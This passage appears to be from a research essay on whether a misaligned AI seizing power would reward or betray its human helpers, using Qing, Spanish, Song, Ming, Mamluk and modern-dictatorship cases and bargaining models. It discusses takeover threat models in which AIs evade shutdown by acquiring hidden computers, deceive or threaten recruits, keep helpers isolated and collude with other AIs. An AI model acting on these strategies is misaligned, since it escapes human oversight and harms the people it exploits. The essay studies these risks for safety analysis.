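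If a fourth man with a strength of 10 joins, the other three have 12 of the total of 22, which is more than half. Each knows that he will be safe once the fourth man has gone, so they expel him, although he is the strongest. He would have survived if he had cut his strength to 2 beforehand. He and the men with 3 and 4 would then have had 9 of the total of 14, enough to expel the man with 5, and none of them could have expelled the other two afterwards. This is why Acemoglu and colleagues find that members of a junta may try to reduce their own power. Members who look only a short way ahead keep expelling people, and the group shrinks in the way the economist Gordon Tullock had expected.

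These coalitions last because each member needs some of the others. A member with more than half the total strength can expel everyone else. The Qing court reached roughly that position within the empire after 1681, and the most capable AI that people worry about would too.

*Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (Svolik 2009) models how a ruler might become too powerful for his allies to remove. A dictator and his ruling coalition share power, and no outside authority can enforce their agreement. The dictator can use his position to gain power at the coalition's expense, and the coalition can threaten a coup to stop him. But its members do not see everything he does, so they may act on a false alarm or wait too long. Svolik calls a dictatorship contested while the threat of a coup still restrains the ruler, and established once he has gained so much power that the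 threat is no longer credible. The allies can therefore lose their protection gradually, without an open conflict that would alert them.

### When a ruler's promise is believable

A ruler who is certain to cheat his supporters later should have trouble finding any. Myerson (2008) models this problem in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*. A leader needs captains to win power and to defeat later challengers, who arrive at random times, but he can rule without them between battles. The side with more captains is more likely to win, and a captain will fight only if his promised pay makes up for the cost of fighting and the risk of losing.

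In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler has an income of 90 a year, a challenger appears once every five years on average, and each battle costs a captain 5. Competition between leaders leads each side to recruit 30 captains, who need 2.5 a year each, so the ruler owes them 75 of his 90. Keeping this bargain has a present value of 100 to him, compared with 360 if he pays nobody and keeps the whole income until the next challenger overthrows him. He will therefore cheat unless he faces a worse penalty than losing his captains' help in the next battle.

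What happens to him depends on how his supporters can respond.

| When the leader cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|
| Only that captain leaves | About 12 captains |
| All the captains hear of it and refuse to fight next time | About 16 captains |
| All the captains hear of it and he falls at once | About 38 captains |

Since rivals have 30 captains, a leader can recruit supporters only if they could bring him down at once. Myerson calls such a group a strong court. The leader benefits from giving them this power because they would not believe his promises without it. Myerson regards tyrants such as Stalin, who turned on their own followers, as exceptions that were possible only because their early supporters misjudged them.

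A court of this kind does not protect everyone who serves the leader. If its members regard someone as an outsider, the leader can cheat that person and still keep the members' trust. Wu Sangui may have been such an outsider. As far as the sources show, the officials in Beijing who opposed his removal worried about expense and unrest, not about what the dynasty owed him.

Formal membership of a court or council may also do little to protect an ally. Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions restrain a dictator only when they give other powerful people real access to the state, which strengthens possible challengers. By this standard, Wu's control over appointments and revenue in the southwest protected him much more than his princely title did.

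But an ally who can punish a ruler for breaking a promise can also attack a ruler who has kept it. Paine includes this danger in a model of power-sharing, and contrasts medieval France, where the greatest duchies were stronger than the king for centuries, with imperial China, where rulers were better at preventing hereditary control of land. The southern domains departed from the usual Chinese pattern. Myerson sees a related danger in a subordinate who is trusted by more people than the ruler is. This resembles Wei Yuan's description of Wu's following among the provincial generals.

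Independent power was the best predictor of violent removal among the Qing's allies. This seems to contradict Myerson, but the difference is probably that his captains act together, whereas Wu, Geng and the Shangs never coordinated well. Each had enough power to alarm the court but not enough to defeat it alone. Allies with no power were in less danger of a violent end because the court had no reason to strike first, but they also had no way to make the court keep a promise.

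Myerson's model also helps explain why Wu's support grew and collapsed so quickly. Backing a challenger makes little sense if nobody else will, even if he promises a fortune, but it becomes reasonable if enough others are expected to join. In the numerical example, a leader with fewer than about six captains could not attract any more even by giving them his entire income. In 1674, each general who went over to Wu made the next defection safer. When the surrenders to the Qing began in 1676, each one made it riskier to stay with Wu.

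### Different numbers for an AI's allies

Writers have applied Fearon's argument to AI, but mainly to conflict between countries. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, for example, argues that a country nearing superintelligence could give others a reason to attack first. The same reasoning applies to a person who helps a misaligned AI, with the AI in the role of the ruler.

Someone who works alone might have a 1 per cent chance of stopping the AI today and none tomorrow. With the same stake of 100 and the same losses from a fight, his threat is worth 0.01 × 80 = 0.8. The AI can prevent a revolt by giving him less than one unit today and nothing later, but only because he has almost nothing to bargain with.

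A helper may be stronger than this early on, because he can tell other people what the AI is doing. His chance of stopping it depends on whether developers, police or colleagues would believe him and could act in time. That chance could be high at first and fall quickly as the system became harder to shut down. But he would gain less than in the model, where the winner takes the whole stake. A helper who exposes the AI does not take over its resources, and may be punished himself.

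A helper who overestimates his future strength may accept too little today. Suppose his chance of winning is 0.4 today and will be 0.1 tomorrow, but he believes it will be 0.3. He expects his position to be worth 24 tomorrow, so he accepts a payment of 8 today instead of acting at once, which would give him an expected 32. Tomorrow he receives only 8, for a total of 16, half of what he could have expected from acting at once. The AI has avoided a fight that it could not have paid him to forgo if he had understood his position. Wu knew roughly how many soldiers he had, but a person helping an AI may have little idea how fast its abilities are growing or how many other helpers it has.

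Allies who cannot find one another lose even more. Suppose ten helpers acting together would have a 0.4 chance of stopping the AI, but each acting alone would have a 0.01 chance. Their joint threat is worth 32, or 3.2 each, while the threat from a helper acting alone is worth 0.8. Isolated helpers are like captains who never meet and so cannot learn that the leader has cheated one of them. Myerson suggests that even a clandestine organisation such as al-Qaeda may need a secure place where activists can meet their leaders, because otherwise they would have little reason to trust promises of later reward. By the same logic, an AI that kept its helpers apart would be safer from them, but anyone who thought it through would have less reason to believe its promises. It could still recruit people who wanted payment in advance, who did not think it through, or who did not know whom they were working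 for.

In Myerson's model, captains have some hold on a ruler because he expects to need them against the next challenger. If the captains can only refuse to fight next time, and a challenger appears once every five years, Myerson's formula implies that the ruler can recruit no one once his rivals have more than about 16 captains. If a challenger appears only once in a thousand years, that limit falls to about two. An AI that expected no further serious opposition would have similarly little reason to keep its supporters' trust.

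### Reputation, and what the models leave out

The worked example covers a single ally, but a ruler who expects to recruit more people has another reason to keep his word. Breaking the promise to pay 15 saved him 7. If the news made later recruits demand more than 7 extra in total, he would do better to keep the promise. Myerson traces the idea to the Greek writer Xenophon, who described Cyrus the Great winning followers by rewarding his captains generously after each victory. Fearon also allows that reputation can make words believable if similar dealings recur often enough.

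For this to work, later recruits must hear how the ruler treated earlier ones and think their own case is similar. The ruler must also still need recruits. If everyone knows who the last recruit will be, that recruit should expect betrayal however well the ruler treated earlier ones. A good record then won't help recruit him, so the ruler loses this reason to keep promises to the second-to-last recruit, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Uncertainty about when recruitment will end can prevent this, and real rulers seldom know when it will.

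The Qing record fits the argument about reputation fairly well. Hong Taiji was lenient with Zu Dashou's relatives while he still had Ming officers to win over, and Qianlong condemned the early defectors only when there were no such officers left to attract. The executions of Shang Zhixin and Geng Jingzhong fit less well, because the court still wanted men from the Zheng family's forces. Those men may have distinguished between surrendered soldiers and princes who had rebelled, or they may have had nowhere else to go.

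The models leave out habit and honour, which may help explain why Shang Kexi stayed loyal after the court moved to abolish his domain, and why Kangxi honoured him after his death. Reputation may account for some of those honours, but it explains the court's long patience with the Old Hanjun less well. People in long relationships often come to feel that they owe each other something, and institutions go on paying people because they always have. An AI might have learned similar attitudes from human writing, or it might have none.

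The models also assume that a ruler and his allies compete for the same things, so whatever he gives them, he loses. An AI's goals might be very different, and it could come to control so much that keeping its promises to a few thousand people would take almost none of its resources. But the rulers in these models break a promise for any gain, however small, so the helpers would be safe only if the AI also had some reason, even a slight one, to keep its word.

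## Other conquests and regimes that kept or removed their helpers

Formal models can explain why a ruler might drop his allies, but neither they nor the history of one dynasty can show whether rulers usually do. Tlaxcala under Spain, the founders of the Song and Ming dynasties, and the Mamluks of Egypt are useful comparisons because their outcomes differed so much, but for the same reason they don't show how common each outcome is. Political scientists' counts of purges in modern dictatorships are more useful for that, though they cover officials inside a regime rather than foreign allies.

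### Tlaxcala under Spain

Tlaxcala, a city-state east of the Aztec capital Tenochtitlan, had resisted the Aztec empire for decades when Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519. Its people fought the Spaniards at first and then joined them. In *Native conquistadors*, published by Oxford University Press, the archaeologist David Carballo writes that the Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, knowledge of the country and of local methods of war, and a safe place to stay. Cortés badly needed that refuge in 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of their capital with heavy losses.

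After the conquest, Spain treated the Tlaxcaltecs better than most other native peoples. The Tlaxcaltecs spent the rest of the century pressing for partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic", and they kept fighting for Spain from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. Like the Green Standard soldiers in China, they were still useful long after the capital fell.

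The Tlaxcaltecs could also bypass the local Spaniards and appeal directly to the king of Spain. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a historian of mixed ancestry, sailed to Spain to present Philip II with a history portraying the Tlaxcaltecs as loyal from the start. One of its pictures shows local people welcoming Cortés with turkeys. The Otomi, who lived on Tlaxcala's northern frontier, depicted the same period with bearded horsemen beheading people. Muñoz Camargo was arguing for the Tlaxcaltecs' privileges, and the need to do so decades later suggests that those privileges were never entirely secure.

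Kokotajlo describes the outcome more harshly, writing that the Spanish betrayed their native allies and broke the treaties they had signed. Carballo's account helps explain why the Tlaxcaltecs could be disappointed despite their privileges. A dominant city in central Mexico normally took tribute from its subjects and left them to run their own affairs, so native allies probably expected something similar, but Spain meant to rule its empire directly. The Tlaxcaltecs kept a better position than their neighbours but lost the independence they had defended against the Aztecs. Smallpox also killed many people on every side of the war, including Spain's allies.

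A misaligned AI's helpers might stay useful for as long as the Tlaxcaltecs did. But the helpers would probably have no higher authority to appeal to, as the Tlaxcaltecs had in the Spanish king, because an AI that had already won would have no one above it.

### Conquest by gaining allies

Kokotajlo's 2020 essay instead uses Cortés and other conquistadors to argue that an AI starting with very few resources could take over without godlike technology. Cortés landed with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1506 and 1513. They also had rivals on their own side. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

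The Spanish and Portuguese had better weapons than their opponents, but not overwhelmingly so, and in several battles Afonso's enemies had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo guesses that the rest of their success came from skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned in earlier conquests. If so, an AI might need only a moderate advantage in these areas. The conflict could be between people with AI advisers and people without them, and the advisers might be the real rulers by the end.

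Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, from June of the same year, describes military takeover as a diplomatic process. The conqueror persuades people to obey him by winning battles and by being the claimant they expect others to obey. Each victory brings allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals can become allies too. By the final assault on Tenochtitlan in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors.

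These numbers make it doubtful that a small force conquered Mexico. Carballo, citing the historian Matthew Restall, calls the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire a myth. A very large Mesoamerican army did most of the fighting, for its own reasons, and the small Spanish contingent that fought with it ended up in charge. This weakens the claim that a tiny group can win by itself, but does little to weaken Kokotajlo's later account. It also makes the allies' decision to join even more important.

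Other critics pointed to disease. Smallpox struck Mexico during the war, and Pizarro arrived in the middle of a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories of the conquests. His best evidence is Afonso's campaign, in which neither plague nor civil war played a part. But Afonso only wanted to take and hold ports, and his campaign did not overthrow an empire, as the conquests of Mexico and Peru did.

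Spain's control was weak in the early years. The Spanish did not speak the local languages, so they worked through native nobles and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour. They had much less success against the Maya, who had no single ruler to capture, and the Portuguese achieved nothing comparable in China or Japan. But people can lose their last realistic chance of expelling an invader long before the invader controls their daily lives. Weak control may therefore be little comfort to the conquered, although it helped the local nobles, because Spain could not yet replace them.

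### Two Chinese founders and their generals

In February 960, Zhao Kuangyin's officers mutinied and made him emperor. He is known as Song Taizu. In the official version, they found him asleep after a drinking party and forced a yellow imperial robe on him. They had given him the army's support, but had also shown that they could make an emperor whenever they liked.

By tradition, Emperor Taizu of Song dealt with the danger from his senior generals at a banquet in 961. He told them that he could not sleep, because their own men might one day force the emperor's robe on one of them. The next day they asked to give up their commands, and he rewarded them with wealth, honours and marriages into his family. The banquet may be a legend, but in the story the emperor removes his most dangerous supporters without harming them.

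This case is hard to explain with the models, because in them an ally who gives up his army cannot enforce a promised pension. The marriages may have helped by giving the two sides shared grandchildren. The emperor also still had rival states to conquer and would have wanted other commanders to trust him. It probably also mattered that the generals had less to lose than Wu Sangui. They held commands in the capital's army, while he had a province, a revenue and thousands of dependants.

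A later Song emperor, Gaozong, was less consistent in how he treated his generals. In 1141, while negotiating peace with the Jin dynasty in the north, he moved three leading generals to civilian posts. One, Zhang Jun, was probably the richest man of the reign. The court executed another, Yue Fei, within months.

Zhu Yuanzhang, or Ming Taizu, founded the Ming dynasty in 1368 with followers who led his armies and organised his government. He gave many of them noble titles, and later had many of them killed. In 1380 he accused his chancellor, Hu Weiyong, of conspiracy. The China Project's *How a 14th-century purge consolidated imperial power in the Ming dynasty* puts the deaths at about 15,000 by the emperor's own estimate, and at more than 50,000 once the later purges are included. Most of the dead cannot have been founding followers, since they included thousands of ordinary officials and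 their relatives, so the total is a better measure of the scale of the terror than of the betrayal of allies. The purges also concentrated power in the emperor's hands, leaving the surviving followers with even less protection.

*Determinants of political purges in autocracies* (Wong and Chan, 2021) studies what happened to the military followers of seven founding emperors, using biographies from the official histories. It uses competing risks models, which estimate the chance of one ending, such as execution, while allowing for others, such as natural death. Officers who had fought in many battles were less likely to be executed, but commanders were more likely to be, especially if they had made their names before the dynasty began. Experience seems to have protected officers unless they also had a high command and a reputation that did not depend on the emperor.

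Purges were most common in the first few years of a dynasty and towards the end of the founder's life. Wong and Chan think the ageing founders were protecting their heirs. Ming Taizu, for example, executed the general Lan Yu in 1393, a year after the emperor's eldest son died and left a young grandson as heir.

The study covers only dynasties with Han rulers, so it leaves out the Qing. Wu Sangui and Shang Kexi were the kind of commander it finds most at risk, but the timing does not match its findings. Kangxi was a young man when he moved against them, nearly thirty years after the Qing took Beijing.

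### Slave soldiers who took power

The sultans of medieval Egypt bought boys from abroad, most of them Turkic, trained them as cavalry, converted them to Islam and then freed them. These soldiers, the Mamluks, were the sultans' best troops. The system should have kept them dependent, because their sons could not become Mamluks and a Mamluk's land grant went back to the state when he died.

Sultan al-Salih Ayyub distrusted his relatives, so he bought about a thousand enslaved boys to serve as soldiers, known as Mamluks, and housed them together on an island in the Nile. They helped defeat a French crusade in 1250, a few months after his death, and captured King Louis IX. When al-Salih's son Turanshah arrived to take the throne, he threatened to replace the senior Mamluks with his own men. The Mamluks killed him that May. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt for 267 years.

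Turanshah and Kangxi both tried to remove armed supporters they had inherited. Wu Sangui was in a distant province when Kangxi's order came, and his potential allies had interests of their own. The Mamluks were together, near a sultan who had only just arrived. Being cut off from family and local ties had probably made them more loyal to one another as well as to al-Salih. They had no legal right to their positions, so their protection was their ability to act together at once.

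The Mamluks were still a danger to each other after they took power. Their 47 sultans ruled for less than six years each on average, and a new sultan usually replaced his predecessor's senior men with his own companions.

### Purges in modern dictatorships

Scholars define purges differently. According to The Loop's *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, some count only cases that end in prison or death, while others include dismissals and demotions. Any estimate of the share of supporters purged therefore depends on the definition used.

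*Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) uses the broader definition. It covers 438 leaders of 111 autocracies from 1969 to 2003 and uses news reports to record the years in which each leader removed or demoted potential rivals in the armed forces or security services. It excludes dismissals for incompetence and the punishment of officers who had resisted the leader's own coup. Purges occurred in 320 of 3,200 leader-years.

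Sudduth argues that leaders purge when a coup is temporarily unlikely to succeed, because the victims cannot fight back, rather than when they fear a coup most. Suppose the officers have a 0.2 chance of overthrowing the leader today, but will have a 0.4 chance next year if he leaves them alone. They will tolerate a purge that halves next year's chance, since 0.2 next year is no worse than 0.2 now. If their chances were already falling, even a mild purge could make them revolt at once. The declining ally in Fearon's model has the same reason to fight early.

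A successful coup creates this kind of opportunity. It shows that the new leader has strong support, so few officers will join a plot against him until that evidence is out of date. Consistent with this, leaders who took power in a coup faced an unusually low risk of being overthrown for about three years, and they purged most at the beginning. Sudduth's estimates imply that their odds of carrying out a purge in the first year were about three times those of other leaders. The difference faded after about six years.

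The odds are still about 2.4 times as high when Sudduth leaves out purges of officers linked to the previous government. Sudduth treats the remaining purges as aimed at people who had helped the leader to power. This is a rough approximation, because those purges could also have targeted officers the leader promoted later.

In *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, Goldring and Matthews (2021) instead tracked 572 individual members of 16 ruling bodies, such as the Soviet Politburo and Chile's military junta, between 1922 and 2020. They counted members as purged only if they lost every leading position. Dictators purged 46 of the 145 people who belonged to the ruling body when the regime began, and 45 of the 427 who joined later. The original members were still more likely to be purged after adjustments for age, length of service, military background and country.

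The regimes were more likely to purge founding members than later ones, but much less likely to kill them. Of the 46 founders purged, they jailed 23 and executed two. Of the 45 later members purged, they executed 20. Goldring and Matthews suggest that killing a well-connected founder frightens the others and might provoke them, while prison cuts him off from his supporters and lets the regime forgive him later.

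Goldring and Matthews found little evidence that founders were in particular danger early on. This doesn't contradict Sudduth, because the two studies measure different things. Sudduth's early peak applies to military purges by leaders who came to power in a coup, while Goldring and Matthews include civilians and several regimes that began in other ways. Neither study shows that a helper who survives the first few years is safe.

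A member of the first ruling body also may not have helped put the leader in power. *Brothers in Arms No Longer* (Goldring and Matthews, 2023) therefore identifies the main plotters of the coups that produced 32 ruling bodies between 1948 and 2000.

| Sample | Group | People | Share purged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ruling bodies, 1922–2020 | Members when the regime began | 145 | 31.7% |
| | Later members | 427 | 10.5% |
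| 32 ruling bodies founded by coup, 1948–2000 | Military and security men who were main plotters | 82 | 17.1% |
| | Other military and security men | 114 | 3.5% |
| | Civilians who were main plotters | 9 | 11.1% |
| | Other civilians | 84 | 14.3% |

Among men with access to force, the main plotters were almost five times as likely to be purged as the others. A dictator knows that these plotters are willing to overthrow a government because they have already helped him do it. Hafizullah Amin, one of the plotters behind the Afghan coup of 1978, kept his position and later had the president killed. The nine civilian plotters are too few for a useful comparison, and five of them came from Czechoslovakia.

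Even so, more than four in five of the military plotters escaped a purge, as did about two-thirds of the founding members in the larger sample. Those counted as unpurged include some who fared badly, such as Babrak Karmal, another of the Afghan plotters, whose rivals sent him to Prague as ambassador to get him out of the country. Others died in office or resigned.

Neither sample of ruling bodies was random, and 160 of the 572 people in the larger one sat in the Soviet Politburo. The main result for founding members still holds when Goldring and Matthews drop any one ruling body. The studies also cover people who might lead a coup, so they are more informative about a minister or general who helped an AI than about a technician who did it one favour.

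### Which cases leave a record

Ming Taizu's purges are much better known than the generals who retired and died naturally. If historians and their readers mostly remember the violent cases, betrayal will look more common than it was. Suppose 20 rulers out of 100 kill their main supporters and 80 pension them off. If people remember nine in ten killings but only one in ten pensions, they will know of 18 betrayals and eight peaceful retirements. Betrayal will seem to happen in 69 per cent of cases, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

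*Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) covers the cabinets of dictatorships from 1967 to 2020. In a typical year, a dictator dismissed about one in seven of his top officials and moved about the same share to other posts. Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus had eight heads of the security police between 1994 and 2020. One became defence minister, six became ambassadors, managers of state companies or secretaries of the Security Council, and one retired. Baturo and Olar find that rulers who reshuffle their officials tend to last longer, while those who rely on dismissals are more likely to lose power. If they are right, a ruler often has a selfish reason to keep his supporters, but only while they could still threaten him.

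The conquistadors are a selected group too. Kokotajlo denies choosing his cases to suit the argument, since three such successes from one small region within a few decades could hardly be a coincidence. He also says that Cortés and Pizarro led him to predict a third case before he found Afonso. But a search for successes cannot show how many expeditions failed. When someone asked him about failures, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same end.

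Failed conquerors never have to decide whether to keep their promises after winning. If those who cheated their allies early tended to lose for lack of support, the conquerors who won would look more faithful during the war than conquerors generally were. Those who kept power would also look more ruthless after the war than was typical if conquerors who trusted their allies too much tended to lose power to them.

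A list of completed purges also leaves out rulers who turned on the soldiers they depended on but failed to remove them. Turanshah threatened to remove the Mamluks but died before he could do it. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, and lost power to him in 1971.

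## Arguments about whether an AI would need, reward and keep human allies

Idi Amin and the Mamluks could overthrow rulers who threatened them because those rulers had no other force at hand to stop them. An AI's helpers would have similar protection only while the AI had no substitute for them. Researchers can now measure what AI systems and robots do without people, which gives some evidence of how long that protection might last. How an AI would treat its helpers afterwards depends on its motives, and we have mainly arguments about those, not evidence.

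### What an AI would need people for

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky asks whether AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if they worked together. He supposes that around 2036 a company builds an AI that can do anything a person working remotely could do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so the company could use the same machines to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Those copies would equal 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population and over a hundred times the size of the US armed forces.

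Because people could switch off the servers running the copies, Karnofsky expects the copies to seek property and computers where they would be safe from shutdown. Human allies could provide these. Because the property would legally belong to a person, the authorities might notice nothing wrong. The allies might help because the AIs had deceived or threatened them, or because of what he calls "genuine promises" of better treatment once the AIs were in charge.

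However, his argument does not depend on allies. He also considers AIs that hide their activities on their own developer's servers, and AIs that governments have already assigned to operate military equipment. Such systems might need few knowing helpers or none. The essay makes a stronger case that allies would be useful than that an AI would need them.

An AI might also depend on people for longer than Karnofsky's numbers suggest. A new medicine or machine must go through prototypes, trials and official approval before it earns any money, and people do much of that work. Even a thousand analysts need managers and a division of labour, so it would be hard to find useful work for hundreds of millions of new workers within a year. Governments might treat the first human-level AI as a military asset and keep it at guarded sites. Its human collaborators would then include soldiers and officials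 who believed they were serving their country and had far more power to stop the AI than a stranger who rented it a server.

The Manchus had soldiers and needed Han skills, whereas an AI would probably have most of the skills but need people for physical work, legal standing and access to guarded places. Its helpers could not bargain with rare expertise, as Tong Yangxing did, and would be useful mainly because they had bodies, jobs or property. An AI that could hire strangers for single tasks through online marketplaces might not need lasting allies even for these purposes.

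### Robots and long tasks

How long an AI would need people for physical work depends on how capable robots become. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots using the company's models picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in containers in the order the line required, succeeding 96 per cent of the time. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, this was a proof of concept, and the company did not disclose its length or the number of attempts.

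A robot that succeeds 96 per cent of the time is useful but still needs people nearby. If its attempts are independent, it will complete 25 in a row only about 36 per cent of the time. An AI that had to keep power stations and chip factories running with robots like these would still need many people.

AI systems have become much more capable at computer work. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates them, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original results showed the time horizon doubling every four months. At that rate, it would grow from one hour to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 44 months. In November 2026 METR added tasks that would take people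 far longer, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. In their report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

An AI that had to stay hidden would need to succeed more than half the time, since one visible failure might lead people to shut it down. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measuring a time horizon at 99 per cent reliability would take many more tasks, although it expects the trend to be similar. METR also found that AI agents do substantially worse when graders judge their work as a whole than when a program checks it.

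Some tasks in the November results called for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models designed new tests of AI ability, but that METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI might therefore want human advisers for longer than it wanted human programmers, if it could recognise when their judgement was better than its own.

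AI systems are also helping to build their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much they speed up research there, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Davidson (2026) concludes in *Updates from METR report* that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, and that AI will take over all of AI research sooner than he had expected. He is less sure that progress would then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit it. If he is right about how soon AI will take over the research, an AI might need its human helpers for only months, even if they expected it to need them for years.

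Unlike the Manchus, an AI could also copy its skills. The Qing court needed about forty years to train enough Manchus to replace the Hanjun in high office. Once an AI can do a job, any suitable computer can run another copy of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, estimate that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or billions of copies if the systems were as efficient as the human brain. Each copy could work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 1,800 for an average American worker.

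Robots would take longer to multiply than copies of an AI because factories have to make them. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs 18 dollars an hour to run, and that this could fall below one dollar after production expands. An office worker might stop being useful to an AI soon after it learned his job. A technician, or an official whose signature the law requires, would probably stay useful for longer.

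### The case that an AI would break its promises

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that an AI would not repay people after it became a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. They discuss a bargain with humanity as a whole, in which people let a young AI grow and it later gives them a large share of the universe's resources. Most of their reasoning also applies to a bargain with one recruit.

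One argument starts with why people keep promises. Anyone who expects to deal with the same partners again needs a good reputation. Natural selection could not easily produce people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake, so it produced a general dislike of cheating. As a result, people sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them.

Developers train an AI by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside it so that it does better at its training tasks. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this process would produce the same general dislike of cheating that humans have. An AI could instead work out when it needed a good reputation and behave well only then. If training did give it some taste for keeping promises, they think it would satisfy that taste in a strange way that did people no good. Similarly, human appetites evolved because they helped people survive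 and have children, but people now satisfy them with foods such as ice cream.

The AI would have no practical reason to keep its word either, since nobody could punish a superintelligence. It might want to bind itself in advance to get the bargain, but people could not tell a real commitment from a lie, or from an honest mistake by an AI that did not know what it would want later. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, from the same website, adds that people would therefore treat sincere and insincere AIs alike, so an AI would gain nothing by being sincere.

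Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to buying a used car. Suppose a working car is worth 10,000 dollars to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller wants 8,000. The buyer should pay only if the car has more than an 80 per cent chance of working. A dishonest seller who knows the buyer cannot tell the difference will offer him a broken one.

Computer programs that can read each other's code can avoid this problem. One such program, FairBot, cooperates with another only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code is different. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences could make deals similarly, but that people could not take part because they cannot read an AI's mind well enough. A group of AIs that had come to power together might therefore keep their agreements with one another and still abandon their human helpers.

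Their historical evidence is weaker than their theory. They say that many people who rose to power betrayed their backers, citing the East India Company, which helped the commander Mir Jafar become ruler of Bengal and soon ruled Bengal itself in practice. But they grant that many rulers rewarded even foreign supporters generously. In the larger sample that Goldring and Matthews studied, about two-thirds of a regime's founding members escaped a purge. This record is only slightly reassuring, though, if those rulers were loyal because of human feelings that an AI would lack.

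### Honour, small rewards and the effects of training

*Honorable AI*, an online essay, proposes a bargain of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares warn against, but only with an AI that would keep its promises even in extreme situations. People would first have to make or find one with roughly human abilities. They would then let it become more powerful if it promised to stop anyone else from building such an AI for a thousand years and to leave humanity half the universe, with the other half for itself.

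The essay describes an AI that never lies and can commit itself, meaning it can make itself into an agent that will do what it has decided to do. When people ask whether it will keep the bargain, it must answer yes or no truthfully. It prefers the bargain to nothing, so it commits itself and says yes. Nobody would need to teach it human values, which would be much harder, according to the essay. The essay also claims that some people would keep such a promise to aliens, and takes this as a sign that honour could arise in other kinds of minds.

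The paper raises several doubts about the plan. Most people would probably fail such a test, and passing it might require having thought carefully about some unusual philosophical puzzles. It is unclear how to make or identify an honourable AI, and a dishonest one would also say yes. The paper's preferred option is a very long ban on building such systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares would accept a promise from an AI if people understood its mind well enough to know it would keep its word. They disagree with the essay about how likely an AI is to have anything like honour and whether people could learn to recognise it, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

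A misaligned AI that was honourable in this sense could not lie to its helpers about whom they served, and it would keep any promise it made them. But the essay's author expects most honourable AIs to be much less kind to people they had promised nothing. A helper who worked for ordinary wages and never asked for protection would have no claim to it.

Recruits would also be far cheaper to reward than humanity as a whole. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the world spends roughly 50 trillion dollars a year on human labour. An AI with that much to spend could give 10,000 helpers a million dollars each for 10 billion dollars, one five-thousandth of the total. If the AI valued each further gain less as it grew richer, giving up that money would hardly matter to it.

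Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would not give up even a small amount to keep a promise when it could lie instead. That follows only if it cares nothing for people or for keeping its word. Caring slightly about either might be enough for it to reward a few thousand helpers, but not for it to give humanity a share of the universe.

Training might leave an AI with some regard for people, because developers train language models on a lot of human writing and then teach them to behave considerately. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a weaker AI might keep its deals while this training still had much control over its actions, but they expect that control to fail in a superintelligence. They think the later system would be like a different person and would feel no more bound by the earlier one's promises than most adults do by promises they made at age four.

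The treatment of the Han defectors also depended on their recruiter's successors. Hong Taiji welcomed them, but his great-great-grandson Qianlong had historians condemn them. Yet the Qing emperors kept the Old Hanjun in the banners until the dynasty fell, so successors do not always abandon old commitments. A superintelligence might have much less in common with the AI it developed from than Qianlong had with Hong Taiji. The good behaviour of weaker AIs is therefore limited evidence of how a more capable successor would treat their human helpers.

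### When people make the promises

Some AI safety researchers have proposed that people recruit AIs instead, by making deals with early misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over and can expect better models to replace them soon. Such an AI might admit that it was misaligned, or work honestly on making later systems safe. In return, people would give money to a foundation, which would spend it on anything harmless the AI wanted.

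The AI would then be in much the same position as a Han gunner in the 1630s, because its help would be valuable only for a limited time and it could not force anyone to pay. People might also use what it revealed against it, and by default it would not remember the negotiation. Supporters of these deals suggest paying part of the money early and compensating the AI for any information it gives away. People could also announce that they will later reward any AI that turns out to have helped, so that an AI would not have to expose itself by asking for terms.

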